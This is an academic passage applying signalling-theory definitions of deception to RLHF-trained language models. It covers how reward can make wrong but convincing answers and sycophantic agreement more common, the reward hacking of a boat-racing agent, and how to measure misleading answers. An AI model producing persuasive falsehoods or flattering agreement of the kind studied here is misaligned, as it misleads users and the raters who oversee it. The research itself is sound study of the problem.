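Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, adapt the biological definition to AI. A signaller emits a signal, and a receiver forms a belief about the underlying state and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if all of these conditions hold:

- The receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain, which may be direct or indirect, short-term or long-term.
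- The action is a rational response to the receiver's belief, allowing for limited rationality.
- The belief is out of line with the signaller's own belief, which presupposes that the signaller has one.

Like Fallis and Lewis, the survey does not require the receiver to lose anything. It is stricter than they are in requiring the sender's gain to come through the receiver's action, but more lenient in accepting a potential gain. The raters in Wen and colleagues' study brought the policy no actual gain, so their case can meet the survey's definition only through a potential one.

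The survey also has to separate deception from ordinary error. A model that invents a citation because it has no access to the real one has made a mistake. If the citation happens to impress a user, the mistake was useful, but it is still a mistake. Chen and colleagues say that an error becomes deception when the model exploits it, and they give three observable signs of this:

- **It tracks utility.** The signal becomes more likely as its usefulness to the signaller increases.
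- **It recurs.** The signal reappears in similar contexts and strengthens over time.
- **It has a causal effect.** The signal changes what the receiver believes and does, and thereby what the signaller gains, and controlled interventions can measure this.

Experimenters can look for these signs instead of an intention. However, RLHF makes it harder to distinguish a lucky error from an exploited one. If an invented citation pleases an annotator by chance and the reward model learns to score such citations highly, training makes them more common, so an error that began as luck now recurs and tracks utility. The survey similarly distinguishes deception from "bullshit", which is speech that is produced without regard for the truth and benefits the speaker only incidentally. But a model can be indifferent to the truth even though training has reinforced its most persuasive falsehoods.

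The causal sign is the hardest to establish, because an experimenter has to trace the whole path from signal to belief to action to gain. Comparing raters' verdicts before and after RLHF covers only the part from signal to action.

The survey counts almost anything as a receiver, including an evaluation system or another AI. One example is a boat-racing agent, described by OpenAI in 2016, that scored points by circling and hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Chen and colleagues treat the scoring system as the receiver, but it counted the hits correctly, so it is hard to say what it got wrong. Wen and colleagues list the same case as reward hacking that misleads nobody, which seems right, because a reward can be a poor measure of what its designers wanted without anyone being deceived about the facts.

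### Is reward a benefit?

In signalling theory, a benefit only has to reinforce the signal, as the added balls do in Skyrms's urn models. Reward in RLHF reinforces answers in much the same way, so a language model can receive a benefit in this sense even though it does not eat or reproduce. Fallis and Lewis even allow the benefit to go to the sender's genes rather than the sender.

The similarity extends to the equations, with some qualifications. The ideal RLHF solution obeys the replicator equation as the pressure β increases. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) shows that the update rule of PPO, the algorithm Wen and colleagues used, also takes this form as the steps become very small, with estimated values in place of fitness. But *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) finds that plain gradient ascent on the weights in a mixture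 of policies does not quite follow the equation, although a variant called natural gradient ascent does. Under the replicator equation, a strategy's proportional growth depends only on how far its payoff exceeds the average, but under plain gradient ascent it also depends on how common the strategy already is. A rare, high-payoff kind of answer therefore spreads more slowly than it would under evolution.

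The comparison also suggests that an answer benefits the policy if its reward is above the average for answers to the same question. Fallis and Lewis apply the equivalent test to the amphibious female's signal 1. Her payoff from it is 4, below her average of 4.5 across the signals she sends, so selection would make it rarer. They then consider her whole strategy, including what she does when she is terrestrial. Its average payoff is 8.3, compared with 6 for always revealing her type and 12 for always sending the same signal. Whether she benefits from adopting it therefore depends on her earlier strategy. For a language model, the obvious earlier strategy to compare against is the reference policy.

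Comparisons between answers should use the reward before subtracting the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. At the ideal RLHF solution, this penalty exactly offsets the differences in reward, so every answer has the same net reward. An experimenter who compared net rewards at the end of training would find no advantage, even for answers that training had made far more common. Similarly, all the signals in use may have equal payoffs at an evolutionary equilibrium.

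The main objection is that a deployed model with fixed weights gains nothing when a user believes a false answer and loses nothing when a user rejects one. A firefly's catches help to keep the flash in existence, even though she does not evolve during her lifetime, because selection would eventually remove the flash if males stopped coming. The model, however, would go on producing persuasive errors even if nobody believed them. Past reward can explain how it came to produce these errors, but does not show that it gains anything from them now.

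Reward can still affect which answers users see from some deployed systems, even when the weights no longer change. Developers can sample several answers from a fixed model and show the user only the one that the reward model scores highest, a method called best-of-N. Developers also choose which models to keep, promote and use as the starting point for the next. Chen and colleagues mention usage figures that influence deployment as a possible gain for the model, and Wen and colleagues observe that companies use crowdsourced ratings to train, evaluate and advertise their models. If persuasive errors improve usage figures or ratings, then misleading today's users helps the model or its successors to persist. None of this applied in Wen and colleagues' study, where reward explains why the errors became more common but the trained policy gained nothing further from them.

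### When training makes a behaviour grow

The reweighting formula shows exactly which answers reward favours. Write π_ref(y) for the probability that the reference policy gives to answer y, and r(y) for the answer's reward. The ideal RLHF policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the reference policy's answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

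Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the best policy by rearranging the formula. Taking logarithms gives

r(y) = (1/β) × [log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + log Z].

The KL divergence between two policies is the average, over the first policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Substituting the expression for r(y) into the RLHF objective therefore gives, for any policy π,

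average reward − (1/β) × KL(π, π_ref) = (1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL(π, π*).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π is π*.

Now let g(y) measure some behaviour, for instance 1 if an answer is wrong but convincing and 0 otherwise. The average of g under the new policy is the average of g × e^(βr) / Z under the old one. Subtracting the old average of g leaves

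change in average g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance among the reference policy's answers. This is Shapira and colleagues' covariance theorem. Z is positive, so the behaviour grows exactly when the covariance is positive.

For example, suppose raters accept all convincing answers and no others, and the reward gives convincing answers three times the weight of unconvincing ones, whether or not they are correct.

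| Kind of answer | Share before | Weight | Share × weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, convincing | 0.30 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Right, unconvincing | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Wrong, convincing | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 2, and dividing each entry by Z gives the new shares. The covariance for wrong, convincing answers is 0.60 − 0.20 × 2 = 0.20. Dividing this by Z gives the 0.10 increase in their share, from 0.20 to 0.30, shown in the table.

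Before training, 50% of the model's answers are wrong, and raters accept 40% of those (20% of all answers). After training, 45% are wrong, and raters accept 67% of those (30% of all answers). The approval rate rises from 50% to 75%. Accuracy also rises slightly, from 50% to 55%, because right answers were more often convincing than wrong ones to begin with. A convincing answer is right 60% of the time both before and after training, which matters for readers who know the frequencies.

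Rewarding correctness as well would not lower the false-acceptance rate. If the weight of every right answer doubles, correctness rises to 71%, and wrong answers that raters accept make up 19% of all answers, slightly less than before training. But the false-acceptance rate is still 67%, because doubling the weight of right answers doesn't change the relative weights of the wrong ones. A model can therefore get much better at a task and expose people to fewer persuasive errors overall, while its remaining errors become harder to catch.

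The direction of change can also depend on how strong the optimisation is. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which rare, very high rewards dominate once optimisation is strong enough. Suppose every answer that agrees with the user's mistake scores 1, while answers that correct it score 0 nine times out of ten and 3 the rest of the time. Agreement has the higher average reward. With β = 0.5 it also has the higher average weight, 1.65 against 1.35, so it becomes more common. With β = 1 the average weights are 2.72 for agreement and 2.91 for correction, so agreement becomes less common.

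### Agreement and reward in practice

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added pressure from the user, who either suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer, then scored them with three publicly available reward models.

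On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The researchers then applied best-of-N to a different model. As N grew, the model agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from.

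The best-of-N result supports the theory well, because the scores predicted the direction of change in a model that had not produced the scored answers. The PPO comparison is weaker evidence, since it involves a single pair of models. The 30 to 40% figure may partly reflect style, because the researchers produced the two groups of answers by instructing the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and did not control for length or warmth. A reward model that gave higher scores to an encouraging tone would seem to favour agreement. The experiment shows which answers are selected by reward, but it does not show what people came to believe, because no people judged the answers.

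A behaviour can also spread without earning any reward itself. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the Price equation for reinforcement learning on language models. Biologists use this equation to describe how the average of a trait changes between generations. For a trait that can be read off the answers, the change in its average equals its covariance with ω, the factor by which training multiplies each answer's probability. In the ideal RLHF solution, ω is e^(βr) / Z, so Shapira and colleagues' theorem is the same equation applied to all of training at once.

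Soubki and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included a hint about the answer, and the model was rewarded only for answering correctly. When hints were right at least half the time during training, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. The Price equation, estimated from one update to the next, closely matched the measured change.

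Whether following hints was beneficial depends on whether we consider a single hint or the whole strategy. Following a wrong hint always produced a wrong answer and earned no reward. But following hints in general earned more than guessing among four options, because the hints were right half the time. The errors were a by-product of a beneficial strategy, much as a long tail might spread among birds because it tends to accompany other traits that help them survive.

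This complicates the use of reward as sender benefit, because a misleading answer may become more common even though misleading anyone earns nothing. Showing that misleading is itself rewarded requires checking whether, among wrong answers only, the persuasive ones earn more. They do in the four-cell example, by a factor of three in weight, but in the arithmetic experiment every wrong answer earned the same. Researchers could run this check on Wen and colleagues' models by comparing the training rewards of wrong answers that raters accepted with those of wrong answers they rejected.

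### What the receiver loses

Skyrms's definition requires the receiver to lose out, although Fallis and Lewis would drop that requirement. For raters on the reading task, the loss can be estimated in dollars. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise, so their expected pay per answer was $3 minus $1.50 times the evaluation error rate. With the task-specific reward model, the error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, and expected pay fell from about $2.36 to $2.12, or 10%. With the general reward model, expected pay fell from about $2.39 to $2.28. These are estimates, partly because the published error rates count "unsure" as a rejection, and the researchers may have paid for "unsure" verdicts differently.

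Whether this counts as harm from the signal depends on the comparison. Skyrms compares the receiver with one who knows the state for certain, who would earn $3 here. By that standard, raters lost 64 cents per answer with the reference policy, before RLHF, and 88 cents after task-specific RLHF. A rater who ignored the model and tossed a coin would expect $2.25. Compared with that, raters gained about 11 cents per answer before RLHF and lost about 13 cents after it. A fairer comparison would be a rater who had three minutes with the story and no argument from the model, but Wen and colleagues did not report one.

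The rater's loss exists only because the researchers paid for accuracy. An annotator who is paid a fixed amount per label earns the same for a wrong verdict as for a right one, and so loses nothing from a persuasive error. On Skyrms's definition, the same answer with the same effect on beliefs could then be deceptive towards a rater with a bonus but not towards an annotator without one. This is a good reason to side with Fallis and Lewis on this point. Users probably bear the larger losses, because they may run the faulty program or repeat the invented statistic, and those losses are not reflected in anyone's pay.

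## Choosing the states for open-ended answers

The payoff table for raters had two states, "answer is right" and "answer is wrong". These do not fit the classical signalling game, in which the state exists before the sender does anything. Shea and colleagues call the state "exogenously determined", meaning that something outside the game determines it. A firefly's species, for example, stays the same however she flashes, but a language model can change the state from "answer is wrong" to "answer is right" by writing a different answer.

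This causes two problems. First, a signal can mislead a well-informed receiver only if the sender uses it in more than one state, as when both types of female send signal 1 in the mating game. But a particular program is either right or wrong for a given programming problem, so it can occur in only one of the two states. A receiver who knew the model's strategy and could work out exactly what each program does would never be misled. Second, training changes how often each state occurs, so a comparison of raters' beliefs before and after RLHF mixes how often the model is wrong with how convincing it is when wrong.

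### Questions with two options

When a question has two options, the state is easy to choose. The state is which option is right, and the signal is the model's choice together with its argument. In the reading task that Wen and colleagues used, the passage determines which option is right before the model answers, and the model can argue for option A in either state.

Suppose a rater starts with a credence of 1/2 in each of two options, A and B, and moves to 3/4 in A after reading an argument for it. If B is right, the rater's credence in the truth falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the log score falls from −1 to −2. If A is right, the log score rises from −1 to −0.42. Once the rater has seen the model choose A, "the answer is correct" and "A is right" are the same proposition, so an experimenter can ask about either.

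With more than two options, the experimenter has to ask raters for more than a single confidence rating. The reading questions originally had four options. A rater who gave 40% to a wrong option could have divided the other 60% among the remaining three in any way, so the experimenter could not infer the rater's credence in the right option from that rating alone.

Using the answer options as the states also better describes a model that ignores the question, like the one in Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's rerun that nearly always gave the same letter. Such a model looks as if it is right half the time if the states are "right" and "wrong". If the states are the options, its choice hardly depends on the state, so a reader who knew its strategy would learn almost nothing from the letter and could be swayed only by the argument.

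### Programs and essays

A programming problem has no short list of options, because countless programs would solve it. A rater wants to know whether they can rely on the program they are reading. Treating each input as a separate question would fit the classical game, since the problem fixes the right output for every input in advance and a program in effect asserts an output for each. But few people read a program to find out the right output for some obscure input.

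A more useful approach treats the program's behaviour as the state and everything the rater notices as the signal, including the layout, names, comments and results of a few quick tests. Programs that behave differently can then produce the same signal, which makes it possible to mislead the rater. The model still influences the state, because it wrote the program, but an experimenter can compare cases in which the state is the same. Wen and colleagues did roughly this when they calculated the false-acceptance rate only on questions that both models got wrong.

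They held the state at "wrong" but let the degree of wrongness vary. In their example about the list of 1s and −1s, one wrong program passed more than twice as many tests as the other, yet both count as equally wrong. Choosing a state for an essay is even harder, because it may be right on some points, wrong on others and leave out the one the reader needed.

### Five ways to divide the possibilities

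Researchers who evaluate long answers have several partitions to choose from, and each needs someone or something to supply the gold label.

| Partition | Usual source of the gold label | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | Untimed experts or a full set of tests | How bad the errors are |
| Graded quality | Share of tests passed, or experts' marks | Which parts are wrong |
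| Claim by claim | A language model that compares claims with retrieved documents | Omissions, order and emphasis |
| Clusters of answers with the same meaning | A person or model that labels each cluster | Arguments, tone, and answers the model never gave |
| Rubric items | Experts, or people who check a model's draft | Framing, and false statements about anything not listed |

Wen and colleagues asked raters only whether each answer was correct, which they list as a limitation of their study. Grades would have distinguished the two faulty programs. O'Connor's *Evolving Perceptual Categories* offers a precedent in signalling theory. It uses "sim-max games", in which some states are more alike than others, so an act suited to one state can still do fairly well in a similar one.

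Grades, however, need an accuracy measure that accounts for how far a rater's beliefs are from the true grade. If a program passes 80% of its tests, a rater who is sure that it passes all of them is closer to the truth than one who is sure that it passes none, but both get the same log and Brier scores. The ranked probability score accounts for this distance. For each cut-off on the scale, it compares the probability the rater gives to a grade at or below the cut-off with the truth (1 if the grade is at or below it, 0 if not), then adds up the squared differences. Grades can still be misleading, because a program that fails one of its 34 tests may be worse than one that fails ten if the one failure is on an input that users enter every day.

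#### Claims

Checking an answer claim by claim avoids part of the structural problem, because a claim about the world is true or false before the model writes it. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several current systems. SAFE uses a language model to split a long answer into individual facts, search the web for each one, and judge whether the results support it. VeriScore first picks out the claims that can be checked. FaStFact reduces searching by first having a model judge the claims it is confident enough about.

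Splitting answers into claims works well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers examined 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the answer, 13 made no sense out of context, and the model missed three claims.

The gold labels are weaker. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) used a language model to label each claim as supported, contradicted or not supported by retrieved documents. For biographies by six models, the supported share ranged from 6.3% to 14.1%. For every model and every kind of text, the largest group was "not supported", which includes true claims that the documents did not cover, so these low shares do not mean that about nine claims in ten were false. An experimenter who treated unsupported claims as false would find misleading signals almost everywhere.

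Claim checking also brings back some of the original problem, because the only claims checked are those the answer makes. A model can therefore avoid an awkward fact by not mentioning it. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of what language models lose when they discuss news articles together, notes that dropping caveats or counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading, even if there are many of them.

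True claims can also mislead through their order. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, split each into events, and had a model retell the events in a different order as a continuous story. In one story, a man is violent before he and his partner break up and she goes out with someone else. In the altered version he is violent afterwards, so her going out seems to have provoked him. Zheng and colleagues measured how often an evaluator scored a faithful summary above an altered one. FActScore, which checks claims individually, did so 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The best evaluator, GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text, did so 64% of the time. A newer model might do much better with the whole text, but checking claims in isolation discards their order however good the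 checker is. The remedy is to add states for the order of events, and a method that did so outperformed the existing claim checkers.

Emphasis is harder to turn into claims. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 language-model configurations the same six facts about an option someone had to decide on, three in favour and three against. Each model summarised them twice, once neutrally and once for an institution with a goal such as raising enrolment. The second summaries still included 98.5% of the unfavourable facts, compared with 99.6% in the neutral ones. But favourable facts tended to come earlier, and the wording became more positive in every model. One summary of an insurance plan described a family's maximum annual cost as "just $8,900".

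Two annotators then compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was goal-directed. For the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, 56% of their judgments were that the goal-directed summary gave a better impression than the facts warranted, compared with 14% for the 25 pairs with the lowest scores. This is good evidence that a summary can pass almost any check of its facts and still mislead. The state that the reader gets wrong is something like "this plan suits my family", which may not be among the summary's claims. The result is not evidence about RLHF, because the models had been told what the institution wanted. The annotators also had all the facts and were judging what other readers would conclude.

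#### Clusters and rubrics

For short factual questions, an experimenter can sample many answers and group those with the same meaning. If the question is when a bridge opened, "1932" and "It opened in 1932" belong together, and one label covers the whole group. The state is the group, if any, with the right year. The experimenter should sample from the model both before and after RLHF and add a state for "none of these", because otherwise the partition may leave out the truth. Long answers rarely share one meaning, and grouping them by conclusion discards the arguments that persuaded people in Wen and colleagues' study.

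Rubrics handle omissions better than the other methods, because someone lists what a good answer should contain before seeing any answer. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMUT, a benchmark built from 1,813 questions that people might ask about things seen through smart glasses. Its rubrics can require every item on a list, a minimum number from a longer list, or steps in the right order. For example, a rubric might list seven acceptable dishes and require any two. Fixed rules turn each rubric into simple checks, and a language model marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted.

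GAMUT penalises contradiction more than omission. At each of three levels of importance, with M checks met, P partly met, S missing and C contradicted, the score is

(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C).

An answer that meets six of ten checks and misses the other four scores 0.6. If it contradicts two of those four instead, it scores 2/12, or about 0.17. The difference between missing a check and contradicting it resembles the difference between withholding information and misleading, but an omission can also mislead. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a medicine interacts with alcohol, and knows that the model mentions such interactions 80% of the time when they exist and never otherwise. If the answer doesn't mention one, the reader should lower that probability to 0.06/0.76, or about 8%. If there is an interaction, the omission has misled the reader, but the rubric would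 count it only as a missed check.

The gold labels in GAMUT come from human annotators who used web sources to check and revise drafts by Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model also scored highest of the 14 tested, at 58.7%. Some of its lead may come from having drafted the rubrics, since people who revise a draft can overlook what is not in it. Statements about anything the rubric does not list have no effect on the score, which is a larger weakness for measuring deception. In Wen and colleagues' example about open-access journals, the invented statistics would not have lowered the score unless the rubric had covered them.

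### A program that fails on rare inputs

The choice of partition can reverse the verdict on a signal, as it did for the firefly's flash. Suppose a program is either fully correct, failing only on rare inputs, or broken, and a rater gives each state a credence of 1/3. The model sometimes attaches a note saying it has checked unusual inputs. It attaches the note to 7/9 of its fully correct programs, 2/9 of those that fail only on rare inputs, and none of the broken ones. A rater who knows these frequencies and sees the note updates their credences to (7/9, 2/9, 0). The program actually fails only on rare inputs.

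| Partition | True cell | Credence in the true cell | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct, fails on rare inputs, broken | Fails on rare inputs | 1/3 → 2/9 | −1.58 → −2.17 | 0.67 → 1.21 |
| Usable or broken | Usable | 2/3 → 1 | −0.58 → 0 | 0.22 → 0 |
| Fully correct or flawed | Flawed | 2/3 → 2/9 | −0.58 → −2.17 | 0.22 → 1.21 |

With three states, the note makes the rater's credences less accurate. If we group the first two kinds of program as usable, the same note makes the credences perfectly accurate. If we instead group the last two as flawed, the note is badly misleading. Both groupings have two states, so the results don't depend only on how finely we divide the possibilities.

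The verdict for three states holds even though the note makes some progress by ruling out a false state, "broken". Fallis and Lewis defend it with the same credences, splitting the rater's change into two imagined steps. The first step, from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/3, 1/3, 0), leaves the credence in the truth at 1/3 but puts all the rest on one false state. This does not improve accuracy by any measure that formal epistemologists have proposed. The second step, to (7/9, 2/9, 0), lowers the credence in the truth and raises the credence in a false state, which is clearly worse. The whole change therefore reduces accuracy by every one of those measures.

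The log score shows where the two verdicts come from. The probability of a state is the probability of its cell multiplied by the probability of the state given the cell, so

change in log score for the state = change for its cell + change within the cell.

For the cell "usable", the change is +0.585. Within that cell, the credence that the program fails on rare inputs falls from 1/2 to 2/9, which contributes −1.170 and brings the total to −0.585. The rater has learned that the program is usable but has been misled about how good it is, and the partition determines whether the measure includes the second effect.

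An experimenter who chooses the partition after seeing the results can often choose whether a signal appears to inform or mislead. Suppose a signal lowers the credence in the true state and in at least one false state. If the experimenter merges the true state with every state whose credence rose, then no credence outside the merged cell has risen and at least one has fallen. The credence in the merged cell must therefore have risen, so the signal now appears to inform. Similarly, if a signal raises the credence in the true state and in at least one false state, merging the true state with every state whose credence fell makes the signal appear to mislead.

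### Which partition to use

One rule is to separate two states only if the receiver would want to act differently in them. A student who needs to run the program once on ordinary data cares whether it is usable, while a hospital that will run it for years cares whether it is fully correct. Suppose each will use the program if at least 75% confident that it meets their standard. The note raises the student's credence that the program is usable from 67% to 100%, so the student runs it, and it works. It raises the hospital's credence that the program is fully correct from 33% to 78%, so the hospital installs a flawed program.

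Shea and colleagues' account of "functional content" gives this rule some support. They ask which states help explain why sender and receiver keep using a signal as they do. If a monkey's alarm call has been useful mostly because of snakes and occasionally because of wild dogs, the call's content includes both, in proportion to the benefit from each. But their account applies only when selection has brought the sender and receiver to a stable equilibrium. Raters who have just encountered a newly trained model are far from one, so the account can only suggest how to partition the states.

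*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines deception by how the audience interprets a message and treats the consequences separately, as damage. Using stakes to determine the states therefore calls for caution, because it brings consequences back into the definition, and two readers with identical beliefs can differ in whether the note misled them. A partial answer is that the decision only selects the question, and accuracy on that question is then measured without reference to payoffs.

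The relevant distinctions between states are the ones that matter to the receiver, because misleading concerns the receiver's beliefs. Distinctions that matter to the sender belong to the separate test of whether the sender benefits. Martínez models signalling with two independent measures of distortion, one for the sender and one for the receiver. In RLHF, the differences that affect reward need not be the ones that affect a user.

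Another rule is to use the partition set by the question that someone asked. "Which option is right?" and "Does this program meet the specification?" each define one. A specification covers rare inputs too, so the note about unusual inputs is misleading on the second question, whatever the student makes of the program. Under this rule, the question is on record before the model answers, and nobody has to guess at a reader's plans. The rule fails for broad requests such as "Summarise this insurance plan", which do not divide the possibilities in any particular way. There, the decision behind the request, whether to enrol, is a better guide.

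Experimenters can also report several partitions if they choose them in advance. Three states can be grouped in five ways, five states in 52 and ten states in 115,975, so an experimenter who searched through them after collecting the data would almost certainly find a convenient one. The most sensible plan is to name one main partition before collecting data, based on the question if it is specific and on the reader's decision if it is not. Raters' credences should be recorded over the finest partition they can manage, because these can be added to get credences for coarser cells, but finer credences can't be recovered from coarser ones. For example, the unit tests in Wen and colleagues' programming task could still sort the wrong programs into nearly right and hopeless, but nobody can now find out how likely the raters thought each of those was.

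### Questions without an agreed answer

Some questions, such as whether a poem is good or a tax is fair, have no gold label because people disagree about the answer or about whether there is one. The accuracy test gives no result for these questions, because nobody can show that a persuasive answer moved a reader away from the truth, even if it changed the reader's mind. Leaving them out of an experiment is honest, but it may exclude the subjects on which people are easiest to sway.

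Open-ended questions often have related factual questions. An essay on whether a tax is fair may affect what readers believe about who pays it, how much it raises and what most economists think of it. Each of these has a state that existed before the essay, and an experimenter can ask readers about them before and after they read it. The result would show whether the essay misled readers about these facts, but not whether it misled them about fairness.

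When experts disagree about a factual matter, using the majority view as the gold label rewards overconfidence. Suppose 70% of experts think a policy reduced crime, and an answer raises a reader's credence that it did from 60% to 90%. If we count the majority view as true, the reader's Brier score improves from 0.32 to 0.02. If we instead treat the claim as having a 70% chance of being true, the expected score worsens from 0.44 to 0.50, because the reader is now too sure. This correction is only rough, because a share of experts is not really a probability of truth and depends on which experts we ask.

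Another approach compares readers' beliefs with what the evidence supports instead of with the truth. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public statements, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one that the evidence and context warrant. Giannouris and colleagues' annotators applied much the same standard. It works when the truth is unknown, as long as people can agree on what the evidence supports, but it can conflict with accuracy. If the available evidence supports a false conclusion, a careful summary of it will make a reader's beliefs less accurate, and a biased summary may make them more accurate.

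## When two answers count as the same signal

The male in the mating game can know how often each type of female sends each signal, because the same few signals keep recurring. His credence after a signal then follows from Bayes' rule:

P(state given signal) = P(signal given state) × P(state) / P(signal).

A language model almost never produces the same long answer twice, so an experimenter can't count how often an answer occurs in each state. With an open model, the experimenter can compute the exact probability of any text, but this hardly helps. For example, an argument about open-access journals has a tiny probability as an answer to one question and almost none as an answer to any other, and the state of that question never varies.

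If every distinct text counted as a separate signal, each signal would occur in only one state, and a well-informed reader could never be misled, as with individual programs. The experimenter therefore has to count some different answers as the same signal, and the result depends on which answers are grouped together.

### What merging signals does

Mutual information measures how much a signal M reveals, on average, about a state S:

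I(S; M) = the sum over all s and m of P(s, m) × log₂ [P(s, m) / (P(s) × P(m))].

The mutual information between signals and states is zero when the two are unrelated. It also equals the average gain in log score from seeing the signal, for a receiver who knows the true frequencies. In the mating game it is 0.23 bits, since the male's mean log score rises from −1 to −0.77.

Suppose 100 answers to reading questions all contain a quotation, and half of the answers are right.

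| Signal | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation matches the passage | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Quotation is invented | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Merged: contains a quotation | 50 | 50 | 50% |

With two separate signals, the mutual information is 0.28 bits. Merging them reduces it to zero, so an informative policy now looks completely uninformative. In general,

information lost = the average over signals of KL(P(S given signal), P(S given merged group)).

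Merging signals never adds information, because a KL divergence is never negative, and it loses none only if the merged signals all lead to the same credences. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which also covers rewriting. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) points out that changing a text without further access to the facts cannot add relevant information. Polishing an argument may make it easier to follow, but polishing alone gives no new evidence about which option is right.

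Mutual information estimated from a sample tends to be too high. If an experimenter sorts 200 answers into 20 groups at random, some groups will contain more right answers than others by chance, and the estimate will average about 0.07 bits instead of zero. If every answer has its own group and half are right, the estimate is one bit, the maximum. Shuffling the gold labels and recalculating shows how much of an estimate is due to chance.

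Kong (2026) explains in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* that every method of estimating mutual information from a fixed number of samples is biased. Switching to another measure does not help much. Kong proves that when there are more kinds of signal than states, no useful measure can have all three of these properties: it is zero when signals are unrelated to states, it never rises when signals are garbled, and it can be estimated without bias from a fixed number of samples.

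### Grouping by visible features

One approach is to group answers by features a reader can see, such as stated confidence, length, quotations or the number of helper functions in a program. The estimate of P(right given signal) is then the share of right answers in each group. Length has to be divided into bands or handled with a regression.

Researchers have studied stated confidence the most. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) measured how often answers containing a given phrase, such as "fairly certain", were right, for seven models and seven sets of questions. It then used these figures to predict accuracy on new questions. The average error was about 8 percentage points when the new questions came from the same set and about 18 points when they came from a different one. A phrase's accuracy largely rose and fell with the model's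 overall accuracy on each set.

Newer models have a similar problem. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models and measured each model's internal confidence by the consistency of its repeated answers. For GPT-5, the average error in predicting that confidence from a phrase was 0.11 within a set of questions and 0.26 across sets, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more stable, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12.

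Pooling questions of different difficulty can hide a misleading phrase. Suppose answers containing "I am certain" are right 80% of the time on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, and the phrase appears equally often on both. Two readers start with a credence of 50% that an answer is right. The one who cannot tell easy questions from hard ones moves to 60%, the pooled figure, while the one who can moves to 80% on easy questions and 40% on hard ones.

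| Questions | Share right | Mean change in log score, reader who can't tell | Mean change in log score, reader who can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | +0.15 | +0.28 |
| Hard | 40% | −0.09 | +0.03 |
| Both | 60% | +0.03 | +0.15 |

In the pooled row, the phrase appears mildly helpful to the first reader, but on hard questions it makes that reader's credences less accurate on average. The experimenter can discover this only by separating the results by difficulty. But "I am certain" on a hard question is a different signal from "I am certain" on an easy one only for readers who can tell that the question is hard. An invented quotation is a different signal from a real one only for raters who look it up.

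The same problem occurs with numerical confidence. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked a small model, Mistral-7B, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people. Confidence scores based on the consistency of its answers matched its accuracy well overall and for American and French people, but were far off for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Grouping loss is the error that comes from giving unlike cases the same score. *Beyond calibration* (2022) can estimate only a lower bound on it, because the true probability for each case is unknown. An experimenter can therefore show that a group contains important differences, but cannot rule them out.

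Adding features reduces this problem but soon makes the groups too small. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 groups, while Wen and colleagues had only 250 questions per task. Liu, Zong and colleagues dropped phrases that appeared fewer than ten times, but even ten appearances give only a rough estimate of a phrase's accuracy. If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points.

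### Grouping by a learned representation

Software can also find the groups. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts. The experimenter can cluster these lists or train a decoder to predict the state from them. The decoder's probabilities should come from answers it was not trained on, because it can memorise the labels of its training answers, which would make the text look more informative than it is.

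Decoders can also miss obvious information. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a number between 0 and 1 and asked them to send a message about it. The models' stated payoff was highest if the receiver guessed somewhat too high. Most messages were bare numbers, and embeddings represent the value of a number poorly. A decoder that used only embeddings therefore found almost no information about the original number, even though the messages revealed nearly everything about it.

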